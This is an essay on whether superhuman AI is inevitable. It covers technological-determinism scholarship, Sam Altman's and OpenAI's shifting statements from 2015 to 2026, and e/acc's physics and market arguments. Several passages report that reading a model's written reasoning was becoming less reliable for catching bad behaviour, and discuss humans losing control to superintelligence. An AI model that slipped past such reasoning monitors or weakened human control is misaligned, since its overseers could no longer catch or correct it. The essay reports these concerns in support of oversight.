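# Is superhuman AI inevitable? The accelerationist claim and the case that technology is shaped by human choice

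## What people mean when they call superhuman AI inevitable

People who disagree about whether superhuman AI is inevitable disagree about what determines which technologies get built. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible," knowingly paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist known as the father of the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely took the opposite view in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025): "Technology happens because people make it happen. We can choose otherwise."

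Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary, and Lovely equates it with human-level AI. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The podcast 80,000 Hours defines it in roughly the same way. Writers switch between the two terms and usually apply their arguments about one to the other.

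Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change. It has had left-wing and right-wing versions. The Silicon Valley version, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its adherents want markets and technology to advance AI without restraint. Wanting AI sooner is a separate opinion from thinking it unstoppable, but the e/acc manifesto combines the two. It describes markets and technology as a single engine, "technocapital", that nobody can stop. Lovely asks why anyone would campaign for something that is going to happen anyway.

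### Four claims in one word

"Inevitable" runs together at least four claims.

1. Eventual arrival: someone will build superhuman AI at some point, however long it takes.
2. Early arrival: someone will build it soon, within years or at most a couple of decades.
3. Fixed form: it will be a full replacement for human labour, as opposed to a set of tools that people use.
4. Futility: attempts to prevent it will fail.

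Lovely grants most of the claim that AGI will eventually arrive. He writes that if humans survive for many millennia, nobody can know that they won't build it. But he denies that AGI is imminent or that resisting it is pointless, and he thinks it matters a great deal whether it arrives in five years or a hundred.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks the timing of AI breakthroughs is close to fixed but that people can still influence what they turn into. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that the basic insights behind neural networks came long before they had much impact, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap enough, any PhD student can run the experiment, so the breakthrough is unlikely to come much later. Yet he also defends putting more effort into AI safety than the market would,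 as with inventing the seatbelt before the car. Lovely gives evidence that the timing is less fixed. The computing power needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but people didn't know it was worth doing. Perhaps both are right, since computing power can exist for years before it comes within a student's budget, but a decade is a long time for governments to act.

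People can also believe that superhuman AI is possible without believing that it is futile to try to prevent it. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at about the human level. Aguirre proposes these limits because he expects that developers could pass that level if left alone, and he thinks that states could stop them.

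Some critics dispute the claim about form. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the dominant vision of autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. They contrast it with a long tradition of building machines that augment human creativity and cooperation. An essay in Prospect similarly contrasts generative AI that helps a person find the right information at the right moment with AGI that sidelines people altogether. Someone who agrees with these critics could still expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, but deny that it has to take everyone's job.

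Whether it is futile to try to stop superhuman AI depends partly on how many people believe it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to the AI debate. In such a prophecy, a false belief makes itself true, as when depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. If legislators, voters and engineers all conclude that nobody can stop superhuman AI, nobody will try, and the conclusion will come true without being tested. But believing that superhuman AI can be stopped is not enough to stop it.

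### Hard and soft determinism

Historians and sociologists debated a version of this claim long before AI, under the name of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of a collection on the social shaping of technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) divide this view into two theories. One, a theory of society, is that new machines change how people live together. The other, a theory of technology, is that machines change of their own accord, or as science advances, and then affect society from outside. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept part of the theory of society and reject the theory of technology. The claim that superhuman AI is inevitable belongs to the theory of technology, so it isn't supported by the plentiful evidence that machines transform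 societies once people build them.

Hard determinism treats technology as a simple cause of social change. MacKenzie and Wajcman's example is the historian Lynn White's thesis that the stirrup produced feudalism. Stirrups let a rider swing a sword or lunge with a spear without falling off, which made mounted shock combat possible. That way of fighting needed armour, war horses and years of training, and so a society organised to support a landed warrior class. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Soft determinism holds that technology influences society without making a particular outcome necessary. On this view, the stirrup mattered, but its effect depended on trade, on whether rulers could seize land for their knights, and on much else.

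*Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Heilbroner (1967), is the classic statement of the soft version, although half of it sounds like the hard version. Heilbroner discussed Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He believed that the technology of production follows a single path, so no society reaches nuclear power before it has electricity. He also believed that each stage imposes a pattern of work. The nineteenth-century factory needed semiskilled or unskilled people who worked in one place, at hours set by when the machinery was switched on and off.

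He then narrowed the claim. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but used much the same technology as old-fashioned capitalism, so Marx would have been nearer the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He added that inventors respond to rewards. The system of interchangeable parts appeared independently in France and England but did not take hold in either country, for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions to hinder it.

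Heilbroner's last step, which bears most directly on AI, was to argue that determinism is a problem of a particular historical period, one in which markets and science have unleashed technical change while the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. If he is right, inevitability depends more on institutions than on machines, and technology becomes less inevitable as the public gains more control over it. He thought that would take far more control than existed in 1967.

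### The bicycle and the power station

The social shaping view goes further than soft determinism. Its proponents say interests, institutions and choices determine which technologies people build and what form they take. Their best-known case is the bicycle, described in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984).

Histories of the bicycle usually run in a straight line from the boneshaker through the high-wheeled "Ordinary" (the penny-farthing) to the low machine of today. Pinch and Bijker drew a branching diagram instead. Around 1880 the Ordinary had competitors such as the Xtraordinary, the Facile and the Club Safety. People at the time regarded these as serious rivals, but the straight-line histories treat them as amusing aberrations. Those histories also give a prominent place to Lawson's Bicyclette, which was a commercial failure.

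Pinch and Bijker explained which designs survived by looking at "relevant social groups", sets of people who share an understanding of what the object is. A feature of a design is a problem only if some group sees it as one. Women were one such group, because custom kept them off the high-wheeled bicycle known as the Ordinary. An 1885 magazine advice column said cycling might be excusable for a woman if it was her only way of getting to church. Another group was anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

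The air tyre illustrates how such a contest ends. According to the lecture notes *The Social Construction*, Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Sports cyclists did not care about vibration, and few people liked a tyre that was ugly and awkward to engineer. Then it turned out to be fast, which won over the groups that mattered. By the end of the 1890s people took the diamond frame and the air tyre for granted. Klein and Kleinman state in *The Social Construction of Technology* that whatever design emerges could have been different.

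The bicycle's history is evidence about what form a technology takes, rather than whether it gets built. All the competing designs were bicycles, and the one group that wanted no bicycles lost. The case gives decent grounds for doubting that AI has to replace workers wholesale, but very little reason to think that anyone can prevent AI. A determinist would add that performance decided even the form, since the faster tyre won.

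Politics has more influence over large technical systems, as the historian Hughes (1991) found in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* when he compared electricity supply in Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one cheap system fed by several large stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity at home and another at the office. The difference came from laws Parliament had passed since 1882, not from any weakness in British engineering or physics. Those laws kept supply within parish and county boundaries, where local governments could regulate it.

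Hughes also explained why such choices get harder with time, an effect he called technological momentum. People can steer a young technology fairly easily, but companies, careers, training and habits later come to depend on it. Even then, he wrote in 1987, technological systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", and most of their mass consists of the organisations and people with a stake in them (quoted in a wiki's reading notes on *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*). Dafoe gives the example of American cities, where a dense centre for pedestrians is hard to create once builders have spread the city out for cars.

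Momentum is weaker than inevitability, and it can run out. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* adds the three phases in its title to Hughes's account of how large systems grow. Dafoe doubts momentum for a different reason. He suspects that scholars overstate path dependence, and that societies mostly end up on the path with the better costs and benefits, whatever they invested in first. But if Hughes is broadly right, the futility claim becomes more plausible as people finance more data centres and more businesses come to rely on AI.

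### Competition as a filter

By the time Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on determinism in the early 2010s, specialists had largely given up on the idea, and colleagues told him it was a straw man. He thought it was a family of claims, which he set out in a 2015 paper. He described several of them in the interview. One is technological politics, the idea that people build their aims into things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot. Others are momentum and Langdon Winner's picture of societies drifting on a sea of unintended consequences. The strongest claim, which Dafoe associates with Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, is that technology has a direction of its own and people serve it.

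The critics replied that historians who look closely at any real case find people making decisions rather than technology acting on its own. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study daily life and individual decisions tend to conclude that people's choices shape the outcome, while those who study centuries tend towards determinism. He compares the long-run scholars to someone who has correctly observed, all over the world, that the water is highest when the moon is overhead, but doesn't know how the moon could move the sea. Critics who study how wind and thrown stones move water would be wrong to dismiss the pattern but right to ask for its cause.

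Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the cause. Suppose many groups are free to live as they like. Each needs resources to sustain and spread its way of life, and eventually they meet in trade or war. When a new technology appears, most groups may ignore it, but if one gains an advantage by adopting it, the rest have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds, the surviving societies are the ones that adopted powerful technologies. Nobody has to intend this result, and competition can heavily constrain it even when each group makes its own decisions freely.

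He places this filter above psychology and culture and below the natural environment, since a society can win its wars and still exhaust its land. Actual defeats can be rare, because people anticipate them. Aircraft designers test their designs in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for planes to crash. Governments and firms likewise imagine what a rival would do to them and adjust in advance. To a historian studying them in detail, their behaviour then looks like ideology or ambition.

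Jedlička takes an old metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe counters that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shogunate gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques. Dafoe interprets the history of London's electricity the same way. Local control suited British politics until it cost too much, and the country moved to a national grid under the pressure of war.

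Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island, and that a nuclear-armed country in a friendly neighbourhood does not choose its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. Japan's example fits the claim of eventual arrival well, but it counts against early arrival because a deliberate refusal held for some two hundred years. It supports the claim of futility only in a sense that few people alive today would care about.

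The mechanism also requires that at least one group will adopt the technology and that rivals cannot agree to abstain together. The adopter must gain an advantage, or at least believe it will, and that belief can be wrong. Lovely notes that the United States built the atomic bomb in a race with Germany that it mistakenly thought it was losing. The expectation of an advantage could push states towards superhuman AI in the same way, even if the first to build it could not control it and gained nothing. Competition would eventually weed out a society that made this mistake, but only after it had built the AI.

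## Sam Altman's statements from 2017 to 2026

Altman made the argument from competition before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which later surfaced in public records. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December. The belief that AI was coming regardless was therefore part of the case for starting the company, and Altman has had a stake in it ever since.

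### "Superhuman AI is going to happen"

Altman made the inevitability claim in its strongest form in *The Merge*, a 2017 post on his blog. He thought humans and machines had already begun to merge, since phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and people in turn improve the AI and build more computing power to run it on. "This probably cannot be stopped," he wrote, because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics don't prevent them. A few lines later he dropped the "probably" and wrote that, unless humanity destroys itself first, "superhuman AI is going to happen", along with genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces.

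Altman thus made three of the four claims. He was certain that superhuman AI would eventually arrive and thought that trying to stop it would probably be futile. He was more tentative about early arrival. Most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075, and he thought it would probably come sooner than most people expected because both the hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were growing exponentially. He did not claim that the merge had to take a particular form. It might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought people could still work out what a successful merge looked like.

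The argument from physics supports only eventual arrival. It sets no date, so the rule is compatible with a delay of centuries, such as Japan's long refusal of guns. Altman also gave no evidence for the rule beyond the words "as we have learned". He closed the post by calling for worldwide coordination, which would be odd if nobody could affect the outcome.

The line Altman borrowed from Oppenheimer in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible", is blunter. It has no "eventually" or "probably" and doesn't mention people, so it implies both that the technology will arrive and that trying to stop it is futile. *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (Metz, 2023) printed the line in the New York Times four years after the interview. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023) recounts that Altman also compared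 OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, which he called "the level of ambition we aspire to".

The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Altman, because a government decided to build it in wartime and paid for an enormous effort. If technology happened simply because it was possible, the project would not have needed such ambition. But he made the remark over a glass of sweet wine, and one of his former advisers told the Times that in a single conversation Altman "is both sides of the debate club", so his written statements are a better guide to his views.

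### Four reasons and a speed limit

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that because the upside of AGI was so great, the company did not believe it was "possible or desirable" for society to stop its development forever. The sentence claims that a permanent stop is both impossible and undesirable, and gives the same reason for both. A large upside is a direct reason for not wanting to stop, but it makes stopping impossible only indirectly, because somebody will always want the benefits enough to continue.

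The word "forever" leaves room for a temporary stop. OpenAI wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. It expected that coordinating to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably be important, if only to give society time to adapt. It also made no firm claim of early arrival and acknowledged that progress could stall.

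The next month an open letter, signed by Musk and many others, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In his remarks at an MIT event that April, Altman did not argue that a pause was futile. Business Insider quoted him as objecting that the letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", while agreeing with parts of its thrust. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, he also complained that an earlier version had wrongly accused OpenAI of training GPT-5, and that the letter ignored safety issues in what the company was adding to GPT-4. Gizmodo called this a non-answer, with some justification, because his objection implied that there was a right place for a pause but he did not name it.

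The fullest defence of futility came in May, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They gave four reasons why it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence:

1. The potential benefits are tremendous.
2. The cost of building it falls every year.
3. The number of groups building it is rising rapidly.
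4. It is "inherently part of the technological path we are on".

Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail.

The first three reasons together explain why stopping gets harder over time, because the benefits give developers a motive, falling costs give them the means, and each new developer is another one to watch. They don't show that stopping was already impossible when the statement was written, and they could equally support acting early. The fourth reason adds nothing, since whether the path is fixed is the question in dispute.

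In the same text, the three men suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. They also wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable.

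They did not explain why an agency that could hold growth to a set rate could not hold it at zero. One possible answer is that a limit on the rate only has to bind the few developers at the frontier, who have less reason to cheat because they can still advance. A permanent ban, by contrast, would have to keep working after costs had fallen far enough for small groups to build superintelligence in secret. This is a respectable case against a permanent ban, but anyone who accepts it also accepts that policy can decide how soon superintelligence arrives.

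Eight days later Altman signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the statement's brevity appealed to AI leaders because it let them talk up the technology's power without committing to any concrete action. That is a fair criticism of the statement, but it is a little unfair to Altman, who had just proposed inspections and a cap. He had not, however, committed OpenAI to slowing down before anyone else agreed to.

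### Past the event horizon

Two years later, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) no longer included a speed limit. It began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, so the metaphor suggests that resistance is futile, though Altman did not argue this. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive soon. In his view, the least likely part of the work, the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4, was already done. He expected AI to drive its own progress by speeding up AI research and earning money to pay for more data centres. Later, robots might build more robots and chip factories. He wrote that "the rate of technological progress will keep accelerating."

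People have to keep these loops going. Investors must finance the data centres and governments must allow them, and Altman assumed they would. He was more relaxed about the form of the technology. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought people would find new ones, partly because they care about each other and not much about machines. He planned to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

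The following month, the comedian Theo Von asked Altman whether AI development should slow down. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* that Altman described a race and said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. This is the same argument as in the 2015 email, which named Google instead of "someone else".

The first hint of a different position came that November, when OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that safety research could help decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI got closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The following April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Both passages put any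 slowdown in the future and attach conditions to it, but *The Gentle Singularity* had not hinted at either position.

### The change in 2026

In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety or society needed time to catch up. They also rejected the claim that AI's form is fixed, which The Decoder reported under the headline *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. They thought full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI had earlier aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but they now expected AI to do a significant fraction of the research alongside humans. The Decoder pointed out that this was in tension with the same post's goals, which still included building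 an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI was again claiming strong progress towards having such a researcher by March 2028, one that would set its own research questions.

Altman's view of how fast AI should be developed changed in July, after a security incident involving an experimental OpenAI model that he said he had "felt very viscerally". "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he told the podcast Invest Like the Best, so that society had time to prepare for what the new models could do. According to Samaa TV, he was also "terrified" that people would use real fears about AI to reserve it for a small group. He was still optimistic about the technology. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him from another podcast the same month: "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "hugely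 positive".

In September, Pachocki (2026) gave OpenAI's technical reasons in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had relied on reading the reasoning that its models write out as they work to catch bad behaviour, but its tests showed that this was becoming less reliable. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until labs shared a safety standard.

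In 2023, Altman and his co-authors had treated the technological path as a reason why nobody could stop. Pachocki also used the idea of a path, but differently. He called self-improving AI "where the current path leads", and then wrote that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed". He kept the competitive reasoning, however, explaining that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improvement because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier.

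Altman told OpenAI's staff on September 11 that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Three days later, he explained publicly that AI progress could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of the future to AI, or one company, person or country could gain too much power through it. NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very Badly* quotes him proposing a "narrow middle path" between the two and adding, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." Exame (2026) reports his view that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. Part of the delay would come from "safety cases", explicit arguments that a training run is safe, which OpenAI now prepares before any run it expects to make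 a model much more capable.

He thought the benefits of this outweighed the drawbacks, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He had told Von nearly the opposite, that the existence of rivals was the reason to hurry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration making his earlier argument in reply to the labs, that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. Altman wanted governments to help with international coordination, but said companies should first do what they could on their own, without waiting for legislation.

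In early November, The Tribune reports, he wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". On November 30 he and Brockman proposed how to apply that constraint. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI set out two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. These limits would loosen only as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

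OpenAI proposed setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI called its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show above all that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

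### What he gave up and what he kept

The limit proposed in 2026 applies to the level AI can reach, whereas the yearly cap on growth in *Governance of superintelligence* limits only its speed, so AI could still pass any level given enough years. The new limit would be a strange proposal from someone who still thought, as Altman did in 2017, that whatever physics allows will happen.

Altman has moved less far from the view that stopping is futile than the phrase "never build" suggests. OpenAI was stating its own preference, and its rivals could still build what it declined to build. Altman has not withdrawn the four reasons of 2023 or said that humanity as a whole could stop. In July he acknowledged that competition between American and Chinese developers would make a global agreement to slow down difficult. OpenAI showed the same concern about competition in its November post, where it supported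 shared standards partly so that cautious developers don't fall behind. But Altman no longer argues that OpenAI has to move fast because others would build the technology anyway. He now says that developers should slow down together and that OpenAI can start before the law requires it.

Altman's position on the speed of AI development has changed, but less than some reports suggest. Samaa TV called his July remarks a notable departure from 2023, when he criticised the pause letter. But his criticism was of that particular letter, and within weeks he proposed a limit of his own. The July remarks differ more from his position in 2025. In 2026 he was also talking about models that OpenAI was already training, whereas the earlier proposals concerned systems that did not yet exist.

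OpenAI has remained committed to building through all of this. In the November post, it wrote, "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI," a few paragraphs before its line about never building superintelligence. The two statements are consistent only if the company expects to find a safe way forward. It still writes about approaching superintelligence and how far beyond people superintelligence should go, so it still believes in early arrival, if anything more strongly than before.

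### Commercial interest and his own explanation

Sceptics have read both the old position and the new one as self-interested. In a Noema essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued against describing superintelligence as inevitable. He observed that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and that once the public accepts AGI as inevitable, it stops asking whether anyone should build it and leaves the future to a small group of technologists.

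Critics have been similarly suspicious of the call for limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a pace that he, as head of a leading AI company, could do something about. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Washington Post, as cited by The Tribune, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Other critics suspect the leading labs of using safety to protect their market positions.

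Commercial interest probably explains some of this, but it could explain either position. Inevitability helps a company attract money and excuses it from blame, while safety rules can burden its smaller competitors. OpenAI's actions are better evidence. Its continued releases suggest that the slowdown has been modest. But in September it paused training of its most capable models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". That is OpenAI's own assessment, but a pure marketing exercise would not have required such a sacrifice.

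Altman explained the change in personal terms. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces in full, he wrote that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about". He said he loves technology and technological acceleration, "but I love people more". The July incident and the trouble with monitoring better explain why he changed his position when he did. Both are evidence that AI is dangerous, but they have no bearing on whether people can stop it, the question he had answered "almost definitely not" in 2015. Costs have kept falling since then and competition has grown, so by the reasoning of 2023 a slowdown should look less feasible now. Altman began to treat a slowdown as feasible when he came to think it necessary, which gives some support to the suspicion that his earlier certainty depended partly on how much he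 wanted the technology.

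## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics and markets

Effective accelerationists make a much longer argument from physics than Altman did in 2017. They claim that the laws of nature favour superhuman AI as well as permit it. Their argument from markets is that governments know too little to steer technology and will do harm if they try.

People often link Altman with the movement, but he is not a member. The Free Press described his position in 2023 as accelerationist and recalled his tweet from the year before, "you cannot outaccelerate me." Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, found that his remarks that October often differed little in substance from a manifesto that Marc Andreessen, an investor and ally of the movement, had published a day earlier. But in May 2023 Altman had proposed international inspections and a cap on AI's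 growth, the kind of control e/acc's founders set out to oppose.

### From Nick Land to Silicon Valley

The British philosopher Nick Land worked out the original version of accelerationism in the 1990s. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he contrasts capitalism with a thermostat. A thermostat corrects every departure from a set temperature, but under capitalism, he argues, commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway process. In his view, the process has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He argues that as the process speeds up, people have less time to make decisions, so by the time they agree that they must act, it is too late.

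Land thinks capitalism is uniquely suited to replacing the human species with an artificial superintelligence, according to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê.

In 2013 the left-wing writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to separate technological acceleration from capitalism. Land dismisses the attempt, arguing that anything able to keep feeding the acceleration is by its nature capital. His position is almost impossible to refute, but only because he defines capital so broadly, and that definition gives no basis for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

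Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in late-night Twitter conversations among a handful of people. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, an unofficial transcript of a later conversation, two founders using the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and Bayeslord recall putting a joke label on beliefs many people already held. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into AI safety. Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Y Combinator president Garry Tan among the technologists it attracted. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in theoretical physics. Fortune (2023) reported that he had founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up.

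*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and named Land, Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". But Andreessen reversed Land's conclusion about who is in charge, writing that "the techno-capital machine works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology.

### The thermodynamic argument

Verdon set out the physics under his pseudonym. The argument of Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, runs roughly as follows:

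1. Life emerged through "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's name for a process in which matter driven by an outside source of energy rearranges itself in ways that absorb the energy and release it as heat.
2. The Crooks fluctuation theorem implies that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder).
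3. Replication puts more free energy to use, and intelligence helps living things find it, so physics favours both.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the most useful of them, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
5. If people let this system adapt freely, it will approach a limit, the "technocapital singularity", and they should help it get there faster.

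The Crooks theorem, on which the second step depends, is a real and exact result. It describes a system that an experimenter pushes from one state to another in surroundings at a fixed temperature, for example by pulling on a folded molecule. *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) gives it in this form:

Pf(W) / Pr(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

W is the work the experimenter puts in during one run, and Pf(W) is the probability of needing that amount. Pr(−W) is the probability of getting the same amount back when the experimenter runs the procedure in reverse. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two states, which is the work the change would take if done infinitely slowly. T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. W − ΔF is therefore the wasted work. If the waste is 10 kT, the forward result is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

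The theorem compares a process with the same process running backwards. It explains why nobody sees a smashed egg reassemble itself, but it doesn't predict that an egg in the fridge will fall out. Marsh (2022) makes this objection to England's theory in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, arguing that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. Verdon's argument requires a comparison between different futures.

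England's own group has tried to supply it. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived an expression for how much likelier a driven system is to reach one outcome, B, than another, C:

ln[P(B) / P(C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome. R is the probability of going back to the start in the same amount of time, which is high when the barriers along the way are low. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat fluctuates. Other things being equal, an outcome that releases more heat is more likely, provided it does so reliably. Other things rarely are equal, though, and a disordered or easily reached outcome can be more likely without releasing much heat. The three physicists state that maximising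 average heat alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome".

The physicists illustrate the effect with a particle in the middle of three hollows, which is equally likely to hop left or right. If an outside force makes the left-hand hollow and its barrier rise and fall together, the particle tends to hop left, and those hops release heat. The more likely outcome here also dissipates more heat, but only because the physicists gave the particle the same chance of coming back from either side. England and two other colleagues later simulated a toy chemical system. Marsh reports that absorbing work caused lasting changes in the system but left it less able to absorb work than before.

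Verdon also cannot rely on a general law that nature produces entropy as fast as possible, because physicists have not established one. Close to equilibrium, systems settle into the state that produces the least entropy, according to *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles*. Farther from equilibrium, the proposed principle of maximum entropy production remains unproven, as *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems* (2017) acknowledges.

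The theorems do provide limits. Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, give the example of a bacterium that divides in twenty minutes. The chance of the two cells turning back into one in the same time is about exp(−10¹¹), and from this they calculate that a litre of growing bacteria has to release at least half a joule of heat per division cycle. This minimum does not imply that bacteria will appear wherever there is enough energy for them to grow. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) is closer to England's view and infers that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation. But the formula it cites for replicators is also a limit, because more dissipation allows faster growth without requiring it.

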